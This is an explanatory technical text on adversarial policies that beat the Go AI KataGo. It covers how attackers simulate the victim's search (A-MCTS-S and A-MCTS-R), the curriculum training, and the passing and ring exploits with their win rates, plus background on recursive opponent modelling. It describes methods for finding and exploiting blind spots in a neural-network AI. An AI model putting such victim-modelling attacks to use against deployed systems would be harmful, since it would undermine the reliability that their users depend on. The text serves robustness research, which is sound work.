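Wang and colleagues do not explain the zero weight, but their training procedure suggests a reason. The attacker's network learns only from positions where it is the attacker's turn, so its value estimates for other positions would add noise to the averages. A finished game can count in full regardless of whose turn it would have been, because the rules decide its value and the network doesn't have to estimate it.

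To see a single visit from start to finish, suppose the attacker is choosing between moves A and B, values run from 0 to 1, and $k$ is 1.1. The search so far has produced these numbers:

| Move | Policy probability | Weighted count | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 60 | 0.52 | 0.126 | 0.646 |
| B | 0.3 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.680 |

1. B has the higher score, so the visit goes to the position after B, where it is the victim's turn.
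2. The search looks up the victim's policy for this position. It gives 75% to a natural-looking mistake, 20% to the correct defence and 5% to everything else. The random draw picks the mistake.
3. The position after the mistake is already in the tree, and it is the attacker's turn again. The search applies the selection rule and picks a follow-up, which is also in the tree.
4. The victim's policy supplies another reply. This time the draw picks a move that the search has not tried here before, so the visit ends and the new position joins the tree.
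5. It is the attacker's turn in the new position, so its weight is 1. The attacker's value head rates it at 0.9.
6. The search updates every position along the path. B's count rises from 40 to 41, and its average from 0.60 to $(40\times0.60+0.9)/41 \approx 0.607$.

If the attacker's follow-up in step 3 had been new to the tree, the visit would have ended there, on the victim's turn. The new position would have had a weight of 0, so B's count would have stayed at 40 and its average at 0.60. Later visits through that position would still count once they reached one of the attacker's turns.

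B keeps its high value as long as the victim's policy favours the mistake, whereas an ordinary search would eventually drop the move.

### The cost and accuracy of the prediction

The search runs each network at most once per position and stores the output for later visits. Most of the computation still goes into predicting the victim. The attacker's network has six blocks of layers, and one evaluation takes about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations. The KataGo network it attacks has 40 blocks and takes about 33 billion, so predicting the victim's replies in one position takes as much computation as running the attacker's network 48 times.

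A-MCTS-S leaves out one detail of how KataGo plays. A Go board looks the same after certain rotations and reflections, eight in all counting the original, and a perfect network would give equivalent moves the same probability in each version. Real networks do so only approximately. When KataGo chooses a move without search, and at the starting position of each search, it therefore transforms the board in several ways, runs its policy network on each version, transforms the answers back and averages them:

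$$\hat\pi_{\text{root}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{g\in S} g^{-1}\circ\hat\pi\circ g$$

$\hat\pi$ is the policy network, each $g$ is a rotation or reflection, and $S$ is a random selection from the eight. The variant A-MCTS-S++ does the same averaging at each of the victim's turns in the tree. This can multiply the computation spent simulating the victim, already the largest part of the total, by eight. Wang and colleagues found that A-MCTS-S++ did no better than plain A-MCTS-S.

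The larger inaccuracy is that A-MCTS-S models the victim as playing directly from its policy head. This is nearly exact for KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search, which corrects some of the policy head's choices. The variant A-MCTS-R addresses this by running the victim's own search at each of the victim's turns, which takes much more compute.

### Training against a frozen victim

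An AlphaZero-style program normally plays both sides of its games and learns from both. Wang and colleagues' attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, because also training on the victim's turns would teach it to move like KataGo rather than to beat it.

The attacker's own network starts with random weights, but after training it would still be a bad model of the victim, because it is never trained on KataGo's moves. It learns which strange moves set up the attack, and in a position with KataGo to move, it would output the move the attacker would make in KataGo's place.

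The attacker's value head also becomes specialised in one victim, because it learns how games against that victim end. Wang and colleagues checked this over 250 games between an early attacker and KataGo without search. Just before the end, the attacker's value head estimated a 98.6% chance of winning on average, and the attacker won 98.8% of the games. KataGo's value head, evaluating much the same positions, put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move in every game.

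An attacker that starts from random weights loses nearly every game against KataGo, and a long run of losses provides little information about which moves were better. KataGo's training code helps somewhat. Besides the winner, the network learns to predict things like the opponent's next move and which player will end up owning each point on the board, so it can learn about Go even from games it loses. This was not enough on its own, so Wang and colleagues added a curriculum, in which the attacker starts against a weak victim and moves on to a stronger one once it wins often enough.

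Wang and colleagues made the victim stronger in two ways. They first had the attacker face successively later checkpoints, which are versions of the network that KataGo's developers saved throughout its training and published. Once the attacker reached the final network, they gradually gave the victim more search.

Wang and colleagues trained two main attackers this way. The first tricks KataGo into passing too early, which ends the game while the attacker is ahead on points. They then gave KataGo a hard-coded rule that stops it from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a second attacker against this version. This attacker, which achieved the 97.3% win rate, lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it.

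| | Passing attacker | Ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First victim | Checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training | A much earlier checkpoint, with a network as small as the attacker's |
| Checkpoints faced | 6 | 11 |
| Victim's search in training | None | None at first, then from 2 up to 131,072 visits per move |
| Win rate needed to move on | 50% | 50%, rising to 75% once the victim searches |
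| Training games | About 92,000 | About 1 million |
| Computation (days on one V100 graphics processor) | 20 | 2,223 |

The ring attacker played about 11 times as many games as the passing attacker but used about 109 times the computation. The victim's search accounts for much of the difference, because the computation needed to produce a training game grows in proportion to the number of visits the victim uses for its real moves. For the same reason, the ring attacker used 14% as much computation as KataGo's training but played less than 2% as many games.

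Methods that work against one checkpoint do not always work against the next. The ring attacker's early methods against the first checkpoint worked poorly against later ones, and its final method worked poorly against the first. Similarly, as the passing attacker specialised in the final network, its win rate against the checkpoint where it had started fell to around 22%, even though that checkpoint is a weaker player. The curriculum therefore probably helps more by giving the attacker enough wins to learn from at each stage than by refining a single trick.

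The starting weights also affect which weakness an attacker finds. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues started an attacker from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights and trained it against the version with the passing rule. It learned to set up positions in which whoever plays first in one corner loses stones there. A sensible player would pass, but the rule forced KataGo to play. The attack relied on this rule, and the attacker lost to KataGo without it.

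Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, kept the search and the training procedure but usually started new attackers from the finished ring attacker, so the attackers didn't have to relearn the basics. For more variety, they started from an early copy of it, saved when it first beat the final KataGo network at one visit per move and before it had learned the ring attack. One attacker trained from this copy found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture. Another, trained from the same copy against a different victim, arrived at a ring attack again.

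## Simulating the victim's own search, and where the recursion stops

Because A-MCTS-S predicts replies from the policy head alone, it can set traps that a searching victim avoids. In the small tree with moves A and B, B is the trap: the attacker gets 1.0 if the victim errs and 0.1 if it replies correctly. Suppose the victim's policy head errs after B 80% of the time, and its search cuts this to 10%. B is then really worth

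$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.19$$

while A stays at 0.51, assuming that the search does not change the replies to A. A-MCTS-S still values B at 0.82, so the attacker plays it and gives up 0.32 per game on average. An attacker that simulates the victim's search values B at 0.19 and plays A.

Training against victims that search corrects only part of the error. The attacker's value head then reflects the victim's search beyond the edge of the tree, but inside the tree A-MCTS-S still weights replies by the probabilities from the victim's policy head. Even if the value head correctly rates the two positions after B at 0.1 and 1.0, the search averages them with weights of 20% and 80%.

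KataGo's replies can keep changing long after the first few visits. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions from games that KataGo had lost while using 1,600 visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win that game. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000. A Go expert on the team picked the positions by hand because they had clear right and wrong moves, so the proportions are weak evidence about ordinary play. Still, a prediction that is right for KataGo at 1,600 visits can evidently be wrong for the same network with more visits.

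### A search inside the search

In the recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, the attacker starts a new MCTS each time the walk down its tree reaches a position where the victim is to move. This inner search uses the victim's network for both players and copies the victim's visit count and other settings. The attacker then picks a reply from the inner search's results the same way the victim would, and the walk continues from there. At its own turns, the attacker chooses moves as in A-MCTS-S.

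A-MCTS-S needs only the victim's network, while A-MCTS-R also needs the victim's search program and settings. The experimenters had both for KataGo, because its program is public and they chose the settings themselves, but an attacker facing a program on someone else's server may not know how many visits it uses.

With matching settings, the inner search is a perfect model of the victim, but the two can still choose different moves because MCTS is partly random. KataGo randomly picks which rotations and reflections to average over at its starting position, so two runs can produce different visit counts. The final move can also be chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to $n_i^{1/\tau}$. If the search after B gives 90 visits to the correct reply and 10 to the mistake, the victim errs 10% of the time at $\tau = 1$ and about 1.2% of the time at $\tau = 0.5$. An accurate inner search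 reproduces these probabilities but draws its moves independently of the victim.

The attacker can calculate B's average value from the probabilities. If it instead ran the inner search once and treated the returned move as certain, that move would be the mistake one time in ten, and the attacker would then value B at 1.0 and play it. Its average result would fall from 0.51 to $0.9 \times 0.51 + 0.1 \times 0.19 \approx 0.48$. The attacker can avoid this by drawing a new reply from the inner search's visit counts on each pass.

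### The cost of a full simulation

Each visit adds at most one position to the attacker's tree. If the attacker stores the result of every inner search, 600 visits therefore need at most 600 inner searches, and the total is roughly the attacker's visits multiplied by the simulated visits. For a victim that uses a million visits per move:

| Visits in each inner search | Simulated visits per attacker move | Compared with the victim's own search |
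|---|---|---|
| 1 (A-MCTS-S) | 600 | 0.06% |
| 100 | 60,000 | 6% |
| 4,096 | About 2.5 million | 2.5 times |
| 1,000,000 | 600 million | 600 times |

According to Wang and colleagues, ten million visits take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. At that speed, the full simulation in the last row would take more than 60 hours per move.

Training with a full simulation would multiply the computation again. In the last stage of the ring attacker's curriculum, with KataGo at 131,072 visits per move, a full simulation would have needed about 79 million visits for each of the attacker's moves. Wang and colleagues trained both main attackers with A-MCTS-S and tried A-MCTS-R only with attackers that were already trained.

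They also propose a substitute that needs less compute, A-MCTS-VM (for "victim model"), but leave it to future work. The attacker would take a copy of the victim's network and train it further on the moves the victim plays against the attacker. Since the victim chooses those moves by search, the copy would learn to predict the search's choices without running it. Planning would take the same amount of compute as with A-MCTS-S. But copying the victim's weights requires white-box access.

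### Simulating less search than the victim uses

An attacker can also run the inner search with far fewer visits than the victim uses. Wang and colleagues recommend this partial simulation against victims that search a lot. They found signs that it helps even when the simulated search is very small.

A small simulated search can work partly because extra visits bring diminishing returns. KataGo's rating against other versions of itself rises roughly with the logarithm of its visits, so going from one visit to 100 gives about a third of the gain of going from one to a million, with 0.01% of the computation. A player's strength is only a rough guide to which moves it will play, but a simulation closer to the victim's strength should at least stop predicting that the victim will make the crudest mistakes.

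The attacker also doesn't need an exact error rate, since B is better than A only when the rate is above about 46%. If the true rate is 10% and a short inner search estimates it at 40%, the attacker still rightly prefers A.

Partial simulation is riskier when the attacker can choose among many traps. Its search looks for moves after which the simulated victim goes wrong, and a victim simulated with 100 visits will go wrong in places where the real one, with a million, would not. The search therefore tends to pick traps that are just too deep for the simulation. A similar problem appeared in Donkers's experiments with bao, where the modelling player did worse than minimax when its prediction looked one move less far ahead than the opponent did. Only experiments on each victim can show whether a small simulation is better than none.

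### Beliefs about beliefs

A-MCTS-R is recursive in the sense that it runs one search inside another. In work on opponent modelling, "recursive" more often describes beliefs about beliefs, where the attacker has a model of the victim, which contains a model of the attacker, and so on. Neither kind of recursion requires the other. A person playing rock-paper-scissors can reason about what the opponent expects without searching a tree.

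Level-k reasoning is the simplest form of nested belief. A level-0 player follows some fixed rule and has no model of its opponent. A level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. If level 0 always picks rock, level 1 picks paper, level 2 picks scissors and level 3 picks rock again. Each level beats the one directly below it, but a higher level is not always stronger. Level 2 loses to level 0, because scissors lose to rock. A player can therefore lose by overestimating its opponent's sophistication. The nested opponents in the M\* algorithm of Carmel and Markovitch have the same structure, with a minimax player at level 0.

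KataGo's search models the opponent as a copy of KataGo. An attacker that simulates this search is therefore simulating KataGo playing both sides. The simulated search contains no model of the attacker, so the recursion stops there. In level-k reasoning, KataGo is the level-0 player and the attacker is at level 1. The same is true when the attacker uses A-MCTS-S. Simulating the victim's search makes the attacker's model of the level-0 player more accurate but doesn't add a level.

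The attacker loses nothing by stopping there, because KataGo does plan against a copy of itself. The attacker could even do worse by assuming KataGo has more insight than that. For example, if a victim errs 80% of the time after B, an attacker that expected it to be ready for the trap would play A and get 0.51 instead of 0.82. The same applies to the later attackers of Tseng and colleagues, whose victims were also frozen.

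A victim can respond to the attacker's behaviour without starting a regress. KataGo's network takes the preceding moves as part of its input, so its reply can depend on how the attacker has been playing. The attacker feeds the same moves to its copy. Zhu and Lin call it a strong assumption that opponents ignore the history and don't learn during play. An attacker with a full copy of the victim doesn't need this assumption if the victim learns by a fixed rule and the attacker can reproduce whatever the victim has stored so far. A new attacker can also run a victim that carries a model of some earlier attacker. The regress starts when the victim's program has to predict the attacker's current program, which in turn has to predict the victim's.

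### When each side models the other

Sang and Chen (2008), in *Beyond Minimax*, worked through a small game tree in which two players score the final positions differently. Player A wants a high number on its own scale, and player B wants a low number on its own. Each player knows the tree, and the cases differ in what each knows about the other:

| Who models whom | A's result (higher is better) | B's result (lower is better) |
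|---|---|---|
| Neither models the other | 4 | 7 |
| A models B | 10 | 3 |
| Each models the other as a minimax player | 3 | 8 |
| A also takes B's model of A into account | 9 | 4 |

In the third case, A heads for the outcome worth 10, as it did when B had no model. But B now expects A to play minimax, and turns towards a position that B scores at 2. A does not play minimax there either, and the game ends at 3 and 8. Neither player predicted this result, and both would have done better without a model. Each correctly modelled how the other would evaluate positions, but underestimated the other's level of reasoning by one.

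Both players can lose at once because the game is not zero-sum. In Go, a wrong prediction that hurt one side would help the other, but the side with the more elaborate model would not necessarily benefit. Sang and Chen object that M\* assumes one player's knowledge always contains the other's, and they ask why the less informed player would keep using a strategy that gives it no guarantee. A frozen program keeps its strategy because it cannot change, so M\*'s assumption suits the attack on KataGo better than it suits a contest between two players who can both adapt.

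If a future victim did simulate its attacker, the two programs would call each other forever unless they had an agreed stopping point. Even with one, a faithful simulation would quickly require too much computation. An attacker that makes 600 visits and simulates 100 victim visits at each one needs about 60,000 in total. If each of those victim visits required a simulation of the attacker's 600-visit search, the total would be 36 million, and one more layer of victim search would bring it to 3.6 billion.

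Two sides with equal compute also cannot fully simulate each other. Running the opponent's whole computation even once would use all of a side's compute, and a search needs to run it at many positions. At least one side must use an approximation of the other that takes less compute, and that approximation determines where the nesting ends.

### Ways of ending the regress

The Recursive Modelling Method ends the nesting where the agent's knowledge runs out. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995), in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, represent each agent's situation by a table of payoffs, with further tables for what it believes about the other agents, what it believes they believe, and so on. The last model in the chain either gives every action the same probability or predicts behaviour without assuming rationality. The agent starts from that model and works back up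 through the tables to its own choice.

In their example, two robots gather information and benefit from each other's observations. Point 1 offers information worth 2 and point 2 offers information worth 4, and each robot's payoff is reduced by its own travel. The first robot assigns a 90% probability to trees hiding point 2 from the second robot. It has no information about what the second robot expects it to do, so it assumes that the second robot treats all of the first robot's possible actions as equally likely.

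On this assumption, the second robot would stay put if it cannot see point 2 and go there if it can. The first robot's expected payoffs are then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{point 1:}&\quad 0.1\times5+0.9\times1=1.4\\ \text{point 2:}&\quad 0.1\times2+0.9\times2=2.0\\ \text{stay put:}&\quad 0.1\times4+0.9\times0=0.4\end{aligned}$$

so it goes to point 2 itself. The method always produces a decision, but the decision depends on the assumption at the bottom. Equal probabilities are a reasonable way to express ignorance about a robot with three options. They would be a poor description of a Go player, whose legal moves are mostly bad.

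Interactive POMDPs extend the idea to agents that act repeatedly and learn as they go. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) adds models of the other agents to the state, so the planner learns about the agents and the world together. An ordinary POMDP treats other agents as fixed noise in the environment, so the planner can't revise its view of them during repeated encounters.

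In the notation of *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023), adapted to an attacker and a victim $v$, a level-$\ell$ attacker has beliefs about

$$(s,\; b_{v,\ell-1},\; \theta_v)$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $b_{v,\ell-1}$ is the victim's own belief one level down, and $\theta_v$ is whatever else shapes its behaviour, such as its goal. To plan well, the attacker has to predict how its own actions will change the victim's beliefs. With unlimited nesting, an exact solution is out of reach and computation can only approach it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define finitely nested versions, which start from a level with no beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

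Their framework can model victims like KataGo, because a model of another agent can be any computable rule that turns what the agent has observed into probabilities for its actions. The rule doesn't have to involve beliefs or goals. The framework also lets the attacker be unsure how sophisticated its victim is. In the tree, an attacker that can't tell whether its victim is naive or has prepared the correct reply faces the same choice as in the restricted Nash response, with the same threshold of about 56% for playing B.

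Unlike nested searches, nested beliefs don't have to multiply the computation with each level. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) simplifies the model of the other agent by assuming that it can fully observe the state of the world. The time needed to predict that agent then grows only linearly with the number of levels. The simplification works best when the agents' sensors and controls are precise. Go has no hidden states because both players see the whole board, but the number of positions is still an obstacle.

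Sang and Chen instead tie the depth of reasoning to what the players know about each other. They call a position decided when both players can work out and agree on everything that will follow. One move from the end, the player to move picks the result it likes best, and the other can predict this choice if it knows the mover's evaluation function. Two moves from the end, each player must also know that the other has this knowledge. Every further move requires another layer of mutual knowledge, so players with $d$ layers can settle the last $d$ moves of a game, and a Go game can last hundreds of moves.

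### Equilibrium as the limit

Following the regress to its end means looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In the tree, the naive victim errs after B, so the attacker plays B. A victim that expects this prepares the correct reply, so the attacker goes back to A. If the victim also replies correctly to A, the attacker gets 0.5, the minimax value, and neither side gains by changing again.

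Rock-paper-scissors never settles in this way, because the best response to each move is a different move, and the levels cycle through all three. If each level is instead a best response to the mix of all earlier levels, the overall frequencies approach one third each, which is the equilibrium. For example, after one rock, the best reply is paper. Paper is also the best reply to an equal mix of rock and paper, but after one rock and two papers, scissors is just as good. This procedure is called fictitious play, and its frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

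Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out two weaknesses of equilibrium as a guide to action: a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium does not specify how to respond when the opponent departs from it. The first is harmless in two-player zero-sum games, where every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same value, but the second is the reason for an attacker to model its victim.

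Programs that can read each other's code can also avoid the circle, at least where they have something to gain from cooperating. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, and neither has to simulate the other. It is provable from their code that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem says that whenever "if P is provable, then P is true" is provable, P is provable too, so a proof of mutual cooperation does exist.

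Lin and colleagues implement a looser version. They write each agent's policy as readable code, and a language model repeatedly rewrites one agent's code as a best response to the other's. They consider neural networks unsuitable for this because feeding one network's weights into another would take too much computation and the weights are hard to interpret. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where the agents' interests largely agree.

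An attacker and its victim in a zero-sum game have no cooperative outcome to prove. In rock-paper-scissors, two deterministic programs cannot both predict the other's move correctly and play a best response to it, because no two moves are best responses to each other. Both can do so only if they randomise, and against an opponent that plays each move with equal probability, even a perfect simulation gives an average score of 0.

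## How much simulating the victim raises the attacker's win rate

Simulating KataGo's search raised the win rate of an attacker that tricks KataGo into passing too early from 15.3% to 87.8%. It made no difference to the win rate of a second attacker, which captures a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. The benefit depends on whether KataGo's search would avoid the trap and on how much the attacker has already learned in training.

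### The passing attack and the ring attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Under the rules Wang and colleagues used, a computer then scores the board as it stands. The passing attacker takes a small corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but if it passes first, the attacker passes too and the game ends with the stones still there. KataGo then gets no points for the empty space around them, so the attacker's corner is enough to win.

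This attack won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo without search. In the 250 games that Wang and colleagues used to check the two value heads, KataGo passed too early in every game it lost. After its last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, even though it was one move away from losing by about 86. Once KataGo had the hard-coded rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,600 test games.

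KataGo lost these games under the rules it was set to play, which were at least as common in its training as any other ruleset. Some Go players objected that it had actually won, because human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. Doing so would have given KataGo most of the board. KataGo has separate settings for playing under human conventions, but the team had switched them off.

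The ring attack, which Wang and colleagues call cyclic, does not depend on how the game ends. In one typical game against KataGo with 1,600 visits per move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the attacker began building a small group that any normal player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74, the attacker slowly enclosed the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring.

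KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. A group is safe from immediate capture as long as it has liberties, which are empty points next to it. Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network may pass information around the ring and count the same liberties several times, so the ring looks much safer than it is. This hypothesis fits the fact that changing a single stone to break the ring can transform the network's evaluation even when the change hardly affects the game.

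These are the main results, with A-MCTS-S and 600 attacker visits per move:

| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | No search | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Ring | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Ring | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Ring | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Ring | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The ring attacker did almost as well against KataGo with the passing rule, winning 95.7% at 4,096 visits. The last two rows are much less precise than the others because each covers only 50 games. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% at a million visits and from 58% to 84% at ten million, so the drop between them could be chance. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the team ran KataGo's search on 10 parallel threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. More threads generally weaken a search with a given number of visits, so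 KataGo at ten million visits was probably somewhat weaker than it would have been with fewer threads.

### Games against amateurs

Neither attacker wins by playing good Go. The novice who beat the ring attacker also beat the passing attacker, by 253.5 points as black and 314.5 as white on a 361-point board, according to *Human games*, a page on the team's website. This attacker had the wrong model of him, but a better one could hardly have made up 250 points.

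The ring attacker's scores against KataGo are also very unlike a strong player's. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the website, lists ten games against KataGo with the passing rule and 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives away most of the board to set up the ring, so it has almost nothing left when the capture fails.

### Eight visits and sixteen visits

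The passing attacker trained only against KataGo without search, and A-MCTS-S also predicts replies as if KataGo did not search. Wang and colleagues tested this attacker, using 200 visits per move, against KataGo with and without search. It won all 160 games when KataGo did not search, but only 15.3% of games when KataGo used eight visits. A-MCTS-R, which simulates KataGo's eight-visit search, raised the win rate to 87.8%. Both versions used the same network and number of attacker visits, so the difference comes from how they predict KataGo's replies.

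Search makes KataGo play better, but it also makes the attacker's predictions less accurate. Eight visits of victim search lowered the attacker's win rate by about 85 percentage points when the attacker used the wrong model of the victim, and by about 12 when it used the right one. Most of the apparent protection from those eight visits therefore came from making the attacker's model inaccurate.

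At 16 victim visits, however, even A-MCTS-R won only 8%. The drop is probably so abrupt because KataGo's search can see that passing loses just by trying a pass, trying a pass in reply and reading off the final score. With eight visits it evidently still misses this in some positions, and an attacker that simulates the search can steer towards them. With 16 it misses it much less often, so even accurate prediction finds the attacker few mistakes to exploit.

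An attacker that also trained against KataGo with search might have done better than 8%. A-MCTS-R corrected the predictions inside the tree, but the attacker's value head had trained only on games against KataGo without search, so it still rated positions beyond the edge of the tree as if KataGo would pass too early. *Pass attack*, the website's page on these games, puts this attacker's limit at around eight visits.

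More search by the attacker did not make up for the wrong prediction. When Wang and colleagues gave A-MCTS-S more visits against KataGo with eight visits, its win rate did not improve. This makes sense because extra visits make the plan more exact against a KataGo that does not search, which does not help if the plan relies on a pass that the real KataGo won't make.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the paper, reported different results. The same attacker won 80% of games at 32 victim visits with A-MCTS-S and over 99% with A-MCTS-R. At 64 victim visits, A-MCTS-R with 200 attacker visits won 49%, while A-MCTS-S with 4,096 attacker visits won 54%. In this version, more attacker search did substitute for simulating the victim's search, and it took less compute. The 4,096-visit search takes at most 4,096 runs of KataGo's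 network, while simulating 64 victim visits at up to 200 positions takes up to 12,800.

For the later version, the team repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, and the attack stopped working at far fewer victim visits. In both versions, simulating the victim's search helped a lot over a narrow range of victim visits and then stopped helping. KataGo's settings affected where that range fell and whether more attacker search could replace the simulation.

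### Simulating the victim in the ring attack

With the ring attack, A-MCTS-S already does well against a searching KataGo, so better prediction can add less. The clearest gain came with an older version of the attacker, which had trained against at most 256 victim visits. Using A-MCTS-R with 200 visits per move, it won all 90 games at every setting tested, up to 128 victim visits, which implies a true win rate of at least about 96% at each setting. It did worse without the simulation, over 60 games per setting.

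The older attacker had more to gain from simulating victims that searched more. With 600 visits and without simulating KataGo's search, it won 99.8% of 548 games against KataGo without search and 72.6% of 548 games against KataGo with 2,048 visits. Perfect prediction could therefore have added at most 27 percentage points at 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues could not test this because A-MCTS-R took too much computation above 128 visits. Giving the attacker more visits helped a little. Its win rate against KataGo with 2,048 visits ranged from 72% to 79.6% depending on how much it searched, with only about 64 games per setting.

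Simulating the victim's search did not raise the final ring attacker's win rate at up to 128 victim visits. A-MCTS-S won every game against KataGo playing without search and 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, so its win rate at visit counts in between was presumably close to 100% already, which left little room for improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the simulation would help against a victim that wins more often.

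The final attacker may also not need to simulate the search because more search may not correct KataGo's mistakes. Wang and colleagues took five random games that the attacker had won against KataGo with a million visits, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. When they gave KataGo a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five positions. If even a billion visits don't correct the policy head's mistake, an attacker that predicts the mistake will be right whether or not it simulates the search.

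Shallower traps are different because KataGo can often avoid them by searching more. In six games that KataGo had lost to the older attacker with 1,600 visits, only three moves separated its last chance to win from the capture of the ring. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found the right move in five of the six positions. In the sixth, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million. An attacker that relied on the policy head's prediction to set such a trap would usually fail against a victim with millions of visits.

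### Won games that the attacker threw away

The ring attacker's losses show how a wrong prediction hurts the attacker. A Go expert on the team examined ten games the attacker had lost to KataGo with the passing rule and 1,600 visits. In all ten, KataGo had built a ring or a shape one stone short of a ring. In four, the attacker could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save it.

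Some of these failures came from the victim model. If the search predicts that KataGo will leave the ring undefended, capturing it now looks no better than capturing it later. The attacker then plays elsewhere, and the real KataGo, which searches before it moves, rescues the ring. In these cases A-MCTS-R found the correct move. Other failures may have come from the attacker's general weakness at Go, or from its own network misjudging rings. In the remaining six games, the attacker never had a clear chance to capture because KataGo broke through the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another group, so a better prediction at the moment of capture could not have changed the result.

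Wang and colleagues then looked at the 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. The attacker had lost nine, and in five of the nine the expert found a position where it had a certain win with correct play. The team took the last such position from each game and ran A-MCTS-R on it with 600 attacker visits and different amounts of simulated search. The last column compares the simulated visits needed for one attacker move with KataGo's own million:

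| Simulated visits at each of KataGo's turns | Positions where the attacker found a correct move | Simulated visits per attacker move, relative to KataGo's search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A-MCTS-S) | 0 of 5 | 0.06% |
| 10 | 2 of 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3 of 5 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 | 6 times |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 | 60 times |

Once the attacker found a correct move in a position, it also found one at every higher setting. The first few simulated visits brought most of the benefit. Ten were enough to find a correct move in two positions and 100 were enough in a third, using a small fraction of the computation KataGo uses for its own move. The last two positions needed far more computation than KataGo uses.

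If the attacker had gone on to win all five games, its record would have improved from 41 wins in 50 to 46, or from 82% to 92%. With 100 simulated visits, the same calculation gives 44 wins, or 88%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that one correct move is enough to win and that the attacker would still have won the original 41 games if it had used the simulation in them.

The second assumption is a serious one because the expert picked only positions that the attacker had misplayed, where a change to the search could help but not harm. A short simulation could still mislead the attacker in other positions. However, the steady improvement in the table suggests that the simulation itself fixed the mistakes. If any disturbance of the search could have fixed them, the successes would more likely have varied irregularly between settings.

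The paper is inconsistent about which search the attacker used in these games. The main text attributes the 82% win rate at a million visits to A-MCTS-S, while the appendix on A-MCTS-R attributes it to A-MCTS-S++, the variant with rotated and reflected boards. Both passages describe 50 games with the same win rate, so they presumably refer to the same games. The discrepancy makes little difference to the comparison, since plain A-MCTS-S also chose a losing move in all five positions.

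Full games are a better test of whether a short simulation does more good than harm. Wang and colleagues ran matches against KataGo with 8,192 visits, changing only the number of simulated victim visits. They used an earlier, weaker version of the attacker, with 128 visits per move, because its win rate was far enough below 100% to show improvement. The win rate tended to rise with the number of simulated visits, even when that number was much smaller than KataGo's actual 8,192.

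Each setting had only 48 games, however, and the win rate did not rise at every step. With 48 games, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so two settings would have to differ by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The upward trend across several settings is better evidence than the difference between any two, but it cannot show how many points a given amount of simulation adds.

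### Better play or a worse prediction

The passing attack shows that victim search can hurt an attacker mainly by making its predictions of the victim's moves less accurate. Wang and colleagues point out that a victim that searches more than the opponents the attacker's network trained against also behaves differently from them. They add that a victim with more search might build fewer rings without being any better at judging them. A-MCTS-R corrects the predictions but removes neither of these complications.

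Testing KataGo on fixed positions removes all three complications, because the ring is already on the board and the attacker makes no further predictions. In ten positions from games KataGo had lost, it usually found a winning move when given more search, so search improves its judgement of rings. KataGo does not seem to win merely by avoiding rings, because the attacker got a ring, or something very close to one, in all ten of the games it lost.

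Ten hand-picked positions are too few to show what share of the ring attacker's losses came from the victim playing better and what share came from the attacker predicting the victim less accurately. Only the passing attack has win rates that allow this split, and the shares changed completely between 8 and 16 visits.

### What the attacker already knows from training

An attacker may not need to predict the victim during the game if its own network has already learned which moves work. Tseng and colleagues tested this with three later attackers, each playing the retrained version of KataGo that it had trained to beat. KataGo used 512 visits per move. The attackers normally used 600, so Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether they were winning merely by searching more than their victims. They reduced the attackers' visits, in the end to no search at all:

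| Attacker's visits per move | Win rates of the three attackers |
|---|---|
| No search | 13–29% |
| 64 | 55–91% |
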